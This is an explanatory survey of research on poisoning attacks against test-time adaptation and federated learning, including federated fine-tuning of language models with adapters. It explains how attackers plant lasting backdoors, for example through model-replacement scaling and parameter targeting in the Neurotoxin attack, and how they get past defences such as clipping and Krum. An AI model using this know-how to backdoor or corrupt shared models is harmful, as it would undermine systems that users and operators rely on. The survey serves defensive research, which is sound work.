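Su, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such experiments overstate the danger. A cloud service doesn't publish parameters that change with every batch, and its users can't normally read each other's uploads. An attacker can't quietly test hundreds of versions of an image, since every query may update the model and could raise an alarm. Other people also keep using the service during the attack.

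Their own protocol gives the attacker the model's architecture and original parameters, which is plausible if the service started from a public model. The attacker keeps a copy and, after each upload, trains it to match the probabilities the service returned. The table compares the three sets of assumptions.

| | Wu and colleagues (DIA) | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
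| Knowledge of the model | Current parameters | Adaptation method only | Architecture and original parameters |
| Other people's images | Can read those in the batch | Hidden | Hidden |
| When the poison arrives | In the victim's batch | Before the test images, or mixed in with other images | Between other people's batches |
| Amount of poison | Mostly 2.5% to 20% of a batch | As few as 10 images | 50% of the stream |
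| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its full range | No limit in the main tests | 13% | 30% |

The last two rows cast some doubt on the claim that the attack is realistic. Su and colleagues strictly limit what the attacker knows, but they allow a large amount of poison. Few users of a public service could supply half of its traffic, and a change of 30% to each pixel is easy to see.

They are also a little unfair to Cong and colleagues, whose attack they call "offline" because the attacker prepares all the poison in advance and injects it before normal use begins. Preparing the poison in advance makes the attack easier to carry out without making it less realistic. Cong and colleagues also state that their attacker can't control the order in which images arrive, and they tested streams that mixed poisoned and ordinary images. The objection is fair for the headline figure of 10 images,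 which came from a test with no ordinary images mixed in.

The older attacks did much less damage under the new protocol. An adapted version of DIA raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 26.0%, and it raised the error of six other adaptation methods by less than 1.5 points. The adapted version of Cong and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error to 33.8%.

Su and colleagues then built two stronger attacks. One makes images for which the classifier divides its probability among all the wrong classes. The other makes images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and spreads these errors across classes so that no single label becomes suspiciously common. Both keep the images' features in the network's inner layers close to those of ordinary images, which helps the attacks cause errors on other people's photos.

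The next table gives the percentage of other people's images that each method misclassified, first without an attack and then under the most damaging attack tested, with the poison spread evenly through the stream. This is an ordinary error rate, so it isn't zero even without an attack, although Su and colleagues call it the attack success rate.

| Method | How it adapts | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
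|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model stays fixed | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| TENT | Lowers entropy on every image | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| RPL | Similar, with a training objective that tolerates wrong labels better | 21.0 → 72.4 | 47.1 → 91.7 | – |
| EATA | Ignores images it is unsure about | 18.0 → 45.2 | 32.2 → 47.3 | – |
| TTAC | Matches features to those of the training data | 17.4 → 34.0 | 31.9 → 40.7 | – |
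| SAR | Filters out unreliable images and avoids unstable parameter settings | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | Uses a slow-moving average, altered copies of images and random resets | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | Weights images by certainty and variety, and blends in the original model | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

An operator can always switch adaptation off, so the fixed model is a useful baseline. On the two CIFAR sets, attacks made TENT, RPL and EATA worse than the fixed model. CoTTA and ROID stayed far better than the fixed model on every set. On ImageNet-C, the fixed model did so badly that even a poisoned TENT was slightly better.

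TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 60.3% without an attack to 92.1% under attack, but the method was already failing. Its error without an attack was higher than the fixed model's, so long-running adaptation was damaging it anyway. One of the older attacks even lowered its error to 33.9%.

CoTTA, which otherwise did well, was also more vulnerable when the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period. A simple attack of this kind raised its error on ImageNet-C from 62.5% to 72.4%. That is still below the fixed model's error, but the increase is much larger than the evenly spread attacks caused.

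Hiding the current parameters offers little protection if the service returns full probabilities, because an attacker can use these to keep a copy of the model up to date. With confidently wrong images against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who could read the current parameters produced an error of 56.8%, compared with 54.1% for one who used the updated copy and 38.1% for one who used only the original model.

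*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) drops another assumption, that the attacker has correct labels for the test images. Even without these labels, the paper's attack in some cases produced an error rate on CIFAR-10-C more than 4% higher than existing attacks did.

The most important new evidence is about immediate damage, which Su and colleagues largely set aside by placing the poison in separate batches. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) put the attacker's images back into the victim's batch, but didn't let the attacker see anyone else's images, the current parameters or the adaptation method. The attacker has only the original model and some photos of their own. They try out changes on many random mixtures of these photos, looking for changes that work whatever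 else is in the batch.

The attacker also has a more selective goal, which is to make the classifier give a chosen label to images that carry a trigger, such as a patch on an object in front of the camera, and treat everything else normally. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests of five adaptation methods and two triggers, images with the trigger got the chosen label 79% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, the rate was below 4%. The mix of predicted labels barely changed, so an operator watching for a sudden rise in one label would probably miss the attack.

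This resembles a backdoor, although nobody tampered with the model during training. But the trigger works only when the attacker's images are in the same batch as the image containing the trigger, so the attacker has to keep submitting images.

Su and colleagues are right that the early work exaggerated the lasting damage, at least for the better adaptation methods, but they don't show that it exaggerated the immediate damage. An attacker can cause immediate damage without seeing other people's images, as long as the attacker's images are in the same batch as theirs. A service could block both kinds of attack between customers by giving each customer separate batches and a separate copy of the model, though each copy would have fewer images to learn from.

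### What the protections do, and what they cost

Su and colleagues also tested which parts of the stronger methods provide the protection. They started with plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added safeguards. The table gives the error on other people's images under their two attacks.

| Safeguards | Confidently wrong poison | Uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Confidence threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
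| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and moving average | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

With a **confidence threshold**, the classifier learns only from images for which its prediction has entropy below a limit. In these tests the limit was 0.05 times the logarithm of the number of classes, which for ten classes means being roughly 98% sure. The threshold halves the damage from uncertain images but does little against images that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Nguyen and Nguyen's poisoned images had even lower entropy than ordinary ones, so a threshold would let them through. The threshold also slows learning, because in unfamiliar conditions the classifier is unsure about many of the images it most needs to learn from.

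**Augmentation.** The classifier also processes randomly altered copies of each image, such as flipped or recoloured ones, and learns to give them all the same answer. This disrupts carefully calculated pixel changes and brought the largest improvement against poisoned images that the classifier confidently mislabels. Each copy requires extra computation.

*R.I.P.* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack on image classifiers that adapt to their inputs. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and doesn't alter any images. They submit ordinary photos with known labels, note which photos of one class the classifier gets wrong, and submit those again. Each repetition makes the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions. Augmentation makes this worse by turning one misclassified photo into several, and the damage grew with the strength of the augmentation.

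ROID held up well in Su and colleagues' tests, but this attack raised its error on CIFAR-100-C from 28.9% to 47.3%, above the fixed model's 39.4%. CoTTA's error rose by only about 1 point. The two findings about augmentation are compatible because random alterations can disrupt a fragile pattern of pixel changes, and a natural photo contains no such pattern. However, the attacker has to occupy the stream for a long time, with little competition from honest inputs. Hoang and colleagues ran the attack for 500 batches of 64 images.

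**Moving average.** The system keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the model and uses it to guide the updates. After each update, every parameter in this copy is set to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the newly updated model's value, so a short burst of poison has little effect. The copy is just as slow to learn from clean images. If conditions changed suddenly and the faster model adapted at once, the slower copy would need about 693 updates to get halfway to the new parameters. Storing it also takes extra memory.

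Slower averages reduced the damage in Hoang and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it. The success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack fell to about 13% against CoTTA, which uses a slower average, but recovered to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, which made their influence more consistent from one update to the next.

**Random restoration.** After each update, every parameter has a 1% chance of being reset to its original value, which the system has to store. After 69 updates, about half the parameters will have been reset at least once, so the effects of both poisoning and legitimate adaptation fade unless new images keep reinforcing them. Restoration helped on its own but added no benefit when combined with the other three safeguards.

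Because Su and colleagues added the first three safeguards in sequence, we can't tell from the table how well augmentation or a moving average would work alone. The combination is still impressive, with an error rate close to that of unprotected TENT when nobody attacks. But this result covers only lasting damage from their two attacks. A slow-moving average of the parameters doesn't stop poisoned images from distorting the statistics of their own batch.

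For that problem, Wu and colleagues suggest blending the batch's statistics with those saved from training. If the saved statistics have a weight of 60%, the 0.5 shift in the earlier example falls to 0.2. On ImageNet-C, giving them much more weight than this reduced accuracy on ordinary corrupted images. In the last few layers, where the attack had the most effect, Wu and colleagues used only the saved statistics. Together, these measures cut DIA's success rate against a standard model by about 50 percentage points when the attacker used 20 malicious images, with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker with more malicious images could still overcome them.

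Another option is to replace the mean with the median. In the example, the 20 outliers would move the median by only about 0.14. Yet Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded about 80% of the time against a classifier that used medians, even though the attacker had prepared the images on the original model, which used means. A median resists a few extreme values, but an attacker can also make smaller changes that move many features together.

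### Poison that spreads between devices

If each device adapts its own copy of the model, one person's images can't affect anyone else, but they can once the devices share their updates. Federated test-time adaptation is federated learning in which each device's update comes from adapting to its own unlabelled images. With TENT, each device keeps its batch statistics but shares the scales and shifts it has altered.

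In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the devices are malicious. Their attacker sees only the shared model the server sends out, and uses the model's past changes to predict the effect of the other devices' next updates. The attacker creates poisoned images using attacks like those of Su and colleagues, again with features close to those of ordinary images. In the main experiment, 5 of 10 devices were malicious and half the images in each of their batches were poisoned.

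The table gives the accuracy of the honest devices. The clean figures are averages over all ten devices when none is malicious.

| Sharing and adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, clean → attacked | CIFAR-100-C, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, TENT | 81.1% → 81.0% | 68.6% → 67.2% |
| Ordinary averaging, TENT | 81.2% → 78.0% | 68.1% → 55.2% |
| No sharing, CoTTA | 81.8% → 78.5% | 66.2% → 61.7% |
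| Ordinary averaging, CoTTA | 81.6% → 74.8% | 65.9% → 50.7% |

The rows without sharing serve as a control. An honest device that receives nothing from the others can't be poisoned by them, yet CoTTA's accuracy still fell by 3 to 5 points without sharing. The five honest devices may have had harder images than the average of all ten. Whatever the reason, it also accounts for part of CoTTA's drop in the shared system. The remaining drop is still large on CIFAR-100-C, at about 11 points for both methods.

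CoTTA was among the most robust methods in Su and colleagues' tests, but here it lost more accuracy than TENT. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA updating far more parameters than TENT, which changes only the scales and shifts. This gives a malicious device more of the network to corrupt. A method that protects a single model well may therefore be a poor choice when devices share updates.

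Three other ways of merging the updates gave almost the same results as ordinary averaging, but none is designed to keep out malicious devices. Half the devices is also a very high share for an attacker to control. Iftee and colleagues say that even one malicious device causes a noticeable drop, though their detailed results are for five.

The attack did more damage when batches were smaller. With TENT and ordinary averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C under attack was 63.5% with batches of 200 images and 47.0% with batches of 10. (These figures also include the clean images on malicious devices.) Iftee and colleagues attribute the difference to each poisoned image having more influence in a small batch. But the poison rate was 50% at both batch sizes, and the smaller batches also meant 1,500 rounds of sharing instead of 75, so the extra rounds may have caused much of the damage.

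## Federated learning with malicious participants

A phone keyboard learns to suggest the next word best from what people type, but most people would rather not send that text to a company. Federated learning keeps the text on their phones. Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank all use it, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

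The server has to accept updates from devices it doesn't control, and it can't see the data used to compute them. In Iftee and colleagues' main test, attackers controlled half of the devices. Real attackers are unlikely to control that many, so the danger depends heavily on how few devices they need.

### A round of federated averaging

In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the shared model. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns the result (or only an adapter, if the clients train one). The server then merges what it receives:

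G' = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

*G* is the shared model at the start of the round, written as a list of parameters, and *G'* is the model at the end. Client *i* returns the model *L_i*, so its update is *L_i* − *G*. The sum Σ is over the clients that take part in this round, while *n* is the total number of clients, including those the server didn't pick. The operator sets the server's learning rate, η, to control how far the shared model moves each round.

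Suppose 10 of 100 clients take part. With η = 10, η/n is 1/10, and the new shared model is the plain average of the ten returned models. With η = 1, the shared model moves only a tenth of the way towards that average.

### Replacing the model in one round

A malicious client could simply train on poisoned examples and return the result, but averaging would dilute its update, and honest clients would soon undo what was left. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a much more powerful method called *model replacement*. The attacker first trains a model *X* that matches the global model *G* on the ordinary task but also contains a backdoor. The attacker then calculates what to send so that the average comes out as *X*.

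To derive this, set *G'* equal to *X* and separate the attacker's model, *L_a*, from the others:

X = G + (η/n)(L_a − G) + (η/n) Σ_others (L_i − G)

When the shared model is nearly trained, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the last term is close to zero. Solving for *L_a* gives:

L_a ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G)

The server multiplies updates by η/n, so the attacker multiplies the desired change by n/η to cancel this scaling. For example, say a model has a single parameter, currently *G* = 0, and the attacker wants it to be *X* = 5. If *n* = 100, η = 1 and all other updates are zero, the attacker sends 500, the server multiplies it by 1/100, and the shared model becomes 5.

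Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 clients and on a next-word predictor that treated about 80,000 Reddit users as clients. The scaling factor was 100 in both cases. In the image task, the attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the word task, the attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. Nobody has to tamper with the input to trigger these backdoors. For example, an ordinary user can trigger the one in the word predictor by typing the sentence.

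A single malicious update in one round planted the backdoor. Accuracy on the backdoor task, the share of trigger inputs that got the attacker's answer, immediately reached almost 100%, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Poisoning only the same client's data failed to plant the backdoor.

An attacker who controls several clients gets picked more often and can keep renewing the backdoor. In the image task, controlling 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. In the word task, 0.01% of clients, or 8 people, gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients, about 2,000 people, for a similar effect. (The paper's introduction puts this at 400 people, which is still 50 times as many.)

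### What clipping changes

The obvious defence is to limit the size of each update. In *norm clipping*, the server shrinks any update whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a set limit.

A limit of 1 cuts the attacker's update from 500 to 1, so each malicious update moves the shared model by at most 0.01 (1/100). Moving the model by 5 now takes 500 malicious updates instead of one. If the server picks 10 of the 100 clients per round and the attacker controls one, that client takes part about once every 10 rounds, so the attack lasts about 5,000 rounds. An attacker with ten clients would need about 500 rounds.

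Clipping therefore makes a single-round attack take many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this and had the attacker scale the malicious update up to exactly the permitted length. A backdoor may also need far less movement than in this example, so the figure of 500 doesn't apply generally. But unrestricted model replacement is now mainly of historical interest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

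Individual updates can leak private data, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server then can't enforce the limit by clipping each update, so it would need another safeguard, such as a cryptographic proof from each client that its update is short enough.

### Averages that ignore outliers

Researchers have also replaced the average with rules that tolerate some bad updates. For each parameter, the *median* takes the middle value, while the *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

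Suppose eight honest clients propose changes of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 to one parameter, and two malicious clients want to limit the parameter's increase. The trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest values.

| What the malicious clients send | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest clients only) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −100 each | −19.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
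| 0.1 each | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Both rules prevent the large error in the second row, but neither gets back to 1.0. The trimmed mean throws out the two malicious values along with the two highest honest ones, which leaves too many low values. The attacker can do the same damage by sending 0.1 instead of −100, and 0.1 looks almost normal.

A shift of 0.2 matters more when the honest clients' updates point in different directions. If every number in the example were 0.9 lower, the honest average would be 0.1 and the trimmed mean under attack would be −0.1. The parameter would then move the wrong way, even though every client sent a plausible value. An attacker who does this to every parameter in every round can ruin the model. The attacker can shift the result further when honest updates normally vary more.

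*Krum* compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the lowest total. With 100 clients of which up to 20 may be malicious, it counts the 78 nearest neighbours. Twenty malicious clients can exploit this by sending nearly identical updates. Each of these updates then has 19 neighbours that add almost nothing to its total, and it only has to be reasonably close to 59 honest ones. If Krum picks one of them, that update alone determines the result of the round.

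Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, exploited these weaknesses in availability attacks. They controlled 20 of 100 clients and pushed each parameter in the opposite direction from honest training. The table shows the percentage of test images that neural networks misclassified before and after an attack by someone who knew the aggregation rule but could see only the data and models on the compromised clients.

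| Rule | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 → 75 | 16 → 90 | 29 → 73 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 → 14 | 10 → 26 | 17 → 69 |
| Median | 6 → 28 | 9 → 21 | 17 → 57 |

When the same 20 clients instead sent random values from the normal range, the errors on digits hardly changed, so the damage comes from updates that consistently push the model in a harmful direction.

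*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) made the attack stronger and reduced how much the attacker needs to know about the system. The attacker estimates the average honest update from the malicious clients' own data, then moves away from it in a harmful direction. In one version, the attacker keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. When the attacker controlled 20% of clients and knew neither the aggregation rule nor the other clients' updates, these attacks cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 30 percentage points under Krum, 39 under the trimmed mean and 40 under the median. Accuracy without an attack was between 54% and 68%. An attacker who knew that the server used Krum needed only 5% of clients to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

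All 50 clients took part in every round of those tests. When the server picked 10 of the 50 at random, the loss under the trimmed mean fell from 39 points to 6.5, and under the median from 40 to 16. Many rounds then included few malicious clients or none, which gave the model time to recover.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence that finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those furthest along it. It cut the worst loss on CIFAR-10 from 37 points to 6, even against an attack designed for it. Later work has found more weaknesses in aggregation rules. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents an attack that lowers accuracy by 8–10% more than earlier ones and warns against regarding existing defences as secure. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, argue that older attacks underperformed against defences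 because their malicious updates were consistent within each round but not across rounds. In the clipping example, 500 small steps add up to 5 only if they all go in the same direction.

Noise that clients add for privacy may not prevent poisoning either. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested systems in which clients randomise their updates before sending them. The error rate under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, exceeded 60% when 15% of clients were compromised and approached 80% when 20% were.

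### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers argued that most research on poisoning federated learning assumes an impossible attacker. Gboard, for example, has about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled 25% of them, a common assumption in these papers, would need 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues propose much lower limits on the share of malicious clients in systems with many devices. An attacker who only poisons data might control 0.1% of clients. They set the limit for model poisoning at 0.01% because the attacker must break into each device and alter its updates. The next table converts the shares in the experiments above into numbers of phones for a service with a billion users.

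| Attack or proposed limit | Share of clients | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| One-off model replacement, no defence | One client | 1 |
| Renewed word-prediction backdoor, no defence | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| *Proposed limit for model poisoning* | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| *Proposed limit for data poisoning* | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Renewed image backdoor, no defence | 1% | 10 million |
| Word-prediction backdoor by data poisoning | 2.5% | 25 million |
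| Making a classifier guess under Krum | 5% | 50 million |
| Fang and colleagues' availability attacks | 20% | 200 million |

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a cost of $25 per phone, so 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 200 million would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid malware detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They point out that anyone able to do this could make more money by stealing passwords.

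They then tested availability attacks on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients. At the proposed limits, accuracy fell by 1 point or less with clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping needs almost no extra computation, so they question whether large services need anything more elaborate.

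More elaborate aggregation rules can also reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Krum, which keeps one client's update and discards the rest, reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients' data differed, as it does between real users. Plain averaging and clipping each reached 86.6%.

The case for clipping as a defense against availability attacks is convincing. The paper's other claim, that even plain averaging is highly robust, is much weaker. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwritten characters, the paper reports an accuracy loss of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. These figures also come from the model's best round in each run. Without clipping, a single malicious update can destroy the model, so the best round may have come before the attacker's first update. An operator who always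 deploys the latest model, rather than saving and testing checkpoints, could not go back to that round.

Plain averaging also benefited from small rounds. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues say real services may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client.

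The argument about cost is weaker for a small consortium. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a compromise unlikely because these organisations have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. That is reasonable for most consortiums, but they didn't test model poisoning in this setting, where the high shares of compromised clients in older experiments are no longer absurd.

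Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) give the most direct reply in *Neurotoxin*. They point out that claims that poisoning is ineffective rest mainly on availability attacks, whereas they study backdoors. The objection is fair, because an availability attack has to overcome honest training on every kind of input, while a backdoor only has to change the answer on inputs that honest clients may rarely see. All their experiments used clipping, with the limit set as tight as it could be without slowing normal training, and they still managed to insert backdoors.

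### Why backdoors fade

An attacker who inserts a backdoor also needs it to last, because honest clients keep training the model afterwards and can remove it. In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker moves the parameter from 0 to 5 and then leaves. If honest updates remove 10% of the remaining change each round, half of the change is gone after seven rounds, but if they remove only 1%, this takes 69 rounds.

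The same pull from honest clients limits a slow attack under clipping. Suppose that each round, one malicious update adds 0.01 to a parameter and honest clients remove 1% of the accumulated change. The parameter levels off at 1 and never reaches 5. If honest clients remove 10%, it levels off at 0.1. If they never update the parameter, it eventually reaches 5. An attacker therefore does best by targeting parameters that honest clients rarely update.

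In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw signs that a backdoor lasts longer when honest clients' data contains little that resembles its trigger. A backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car outlasted one triggered by green cars, probably because the honest clients' photos contained more things that looked like green cars. In the word predictor, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and clients updated only the parameters for words in their own text. Backdoors that used unusual sentences therefore lasted longer, though even a poor one that used a common sentence survived for more than 20 rounds.

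In Neurotoxin, the attacker deliberately chooses which parameters to alter. A small fraction of the parameters accounts for most of the change in a typical round. The attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round and trains the backdoor without altering them. The attack works even when the trigger consists of common words.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's *lifespan*, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its accuracy falls below 50%. In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and vanished after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and took more than 170 to vanish. When the trigger was a single common word, Neurotoxin raised the lifespan from 32 rounds to 122. In most of their tests, Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as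 long.

In one test, adding a little random noise to the shared model shortened the lifespan of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of an ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. Noise alters every parameter, including those that honest participants' updates barely change, which Neurotoxin targets. Even with the noise, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one.

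The attackers in these tests supplied between 0.2% and 1% of all updates. In a larger test with 100 devices per round, they supplied 150 of 300,000 updates, or 0.05%, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds. That 0.05% share is five times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning, but much closer to it than the 20% in the older availability attacks. However, one malicious device took part in every round of the attack. If the server picked clients at random, an attacker with 0.05% of them would appear in only about one round in 20, and the backdoor would fade between those rounds. Neurotoxin therefore shows that clipping doesn't reliably stop backdoors, but not whether an attacker with a realistic number of phones could plant one in a very large service.

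### More attackers, or cleverer ones?

Other researchers have tried to strengthen backdoors by splitting the trigger between several malicious clients, each of which trains on one piece. Many studies report that the resulting backdoor is stronger and lasts longer than one planted by a single attacker using the whole trigger. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found that none had compared attackers using a split trigger with the same number of attackers each using the whole trigger.

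They made the comparison themselves in 875 training runs on image classifiers. They measured attack success as the share of images from outside the target class that the model assigned to that class when the full trigger was present. Adding attackers raised attack success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. When the number of attackers was fixed and both methods were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image, but not when they were in the compact layout of the original attack. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from having more malicious clients, which supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' emphasis on how many clients an attacker can control.

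Models trained on the pieces of a split trigger usually responded to a single piece nearly as well as to the whole trigger, with a median of 86% of the full success rate. A defence that removes only the response to the full trigger could therefore leave the responses to individual pieces in place.

Evidence on how long backdoors last is still incomplete. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies did not measure the backdoor after a period of only honest training. One attack that was tested this way kept success rates of 58% to 99.5% after 120 honest rounds, depending on the dataset, but it needed 14 malicious clients to cover all its combinations of trigger pieces.

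### Flipping bits under a clipping limit

An attacker may be able to poison a federated model without taking over a client. In *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a client's memory while a group of clients fine-tuned a public pretrained model. The attack relies on Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the client but doesn't see the client's training data.

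Flipping one bit in a stored parameter can change its value greatly, but the server's averaging dilutes the change. The attacker therefore estimates the parameter's value after averaging and flips another bit the next time the client takes part, moving the parameter towards its target over several rounds. With 10 clients and 5 per round, planting a backdoor in a ResNet-18 image classifier took 165 bit flips over 19 rounds, with no more than 10 in any round. The attack success rate reached 94%, counting any wrong answer when the trigger was present as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label. With 100 clients and 10 per round, the attack needed 347 flips over 44 rounds.

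The backdoor was unusually durable: its success rate on ResNet-18 was still very high after more than 1,000 rounds. Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted under 200 rounds in the tests above, but the results come from different models, tasks and definitions of success, so they don't show which method's backdoors last longer.

Clipping kept the basic attack from planting the backdoor properly when the limit was below 1. At 1, which is at the low end of what other studies use, the attack partly succeeded. Vuillod and colleagues then designed an adaptive version that makes smaller changes to stay under the limit. It got past most of the limits they tried, and even at the tightest, 0.25, its success rate eventually levelled off at about 80%.

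The adaptive version needs about four times as many bit flips, including several in the same number within one round. Vuillod and colleagues consider this unrealistic with Rowhammer because the vulnerable memory cells are too far apart. Clipping therefore protects mainly by making the attack physically impractical, and a more precise way of changing memory would weaken that protection. They also found that a higher learning rate on the clients disrupted the attack, but too high a rate made ordinary training unstable.

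### Whether personalisation removes a backdoor

In *personalised federated learning*, each client adapts the shared model to its own data before using it. Some methods fine-tune the whole model on the device, while others share most of the layers but keep a few private, such as the final ones that turn features into a label. An honest client's data contains no poison, so this extra training might erase a backdoor the way honest rounds do.

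Personalising a federated model often removes a backdoor. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) found that existing backdoor attacks, including model replacement and Neurotoxin, failed to carry over into personalised models on a dataset of clothing images. Fine-tuning erased the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Private layers also hindered the attacks, because the attacker could poison only the shared layers.

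Lyu and colleagues then built an attack that survives personalisation. The attacker adjusts the trigger during training, rather than fixing it in advance, until learning the backdoor requires nearly the same parameter changes as learning the ordinary task. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore tends to leave the backdoor in place. The attack worked against ten personalisation methods and got past six defences, four on the server and two on the clients. This suggests that personalisation is a useful defence only against attackers who haven't planned for it.

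Personalisation helps even less against availability attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that it can't repair a shared model that is already badly corrupted, so the server still needs its own protection. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested personalisation and server-side defences together on models that predict engine wear. The strongest defence in its tests combined Krum with a method that keeps the final layers private. The paper did not test whether clipping, which takes less computation, could replace Krum in that combination. An alternative would be useful because Krum can itself be attacked. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack that trains backdoored updates so that Krum will select them, using no more malicious clients than the rule is supposed to tolerate.

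## Federated fine-tuning of language models with adapters

A language model has billions of parameters, too many for most clients to send back every round, so they usually train and send only an adapter. For example, *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter with 3.41 million parameters for a model with 8 billion. This cuts the data each client sends by more than 99.9%, but the server then receives the change to the model in two separate pieces.

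### Checking the pieces but not the product

In a LoRA adapter, only the product of the two thin matrices, A and B, changes the model. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. In a common design called FedIT, each client sends its A and B, and the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately:

new weights = original weights + (average of A) × (average of B)

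The server also checks A and B separately, which isn't enough because their product determines how the model changes. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and an honest client sends (1, 1) while a malicious one sends (1, −1). Both pairs pass a size limit because their entries are all the same size, but their products, 1 and −1, change the model in opposite directions. Rejecting negative numbers wouldn't help, because it would also reject (−1, −1), which has the same product as (1, 1) and is equally harmless.

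Averaging the pieces separately causes another problem. If two honest clients send (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both are asking for a change of 1, but both averages are zero and the model doesn't change at all. When some clients are malicious, the averages also mix their matrices with honest ones. Let A_h and B_h be the honest clients' averages and A_m and B_m the malicious clients' averages. If 20% of clients are malicious, the product is:

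0.64 A_h B_h + 0.16 A_h B_m + 0.16 A_m B_h + 0.04 A_m B_m

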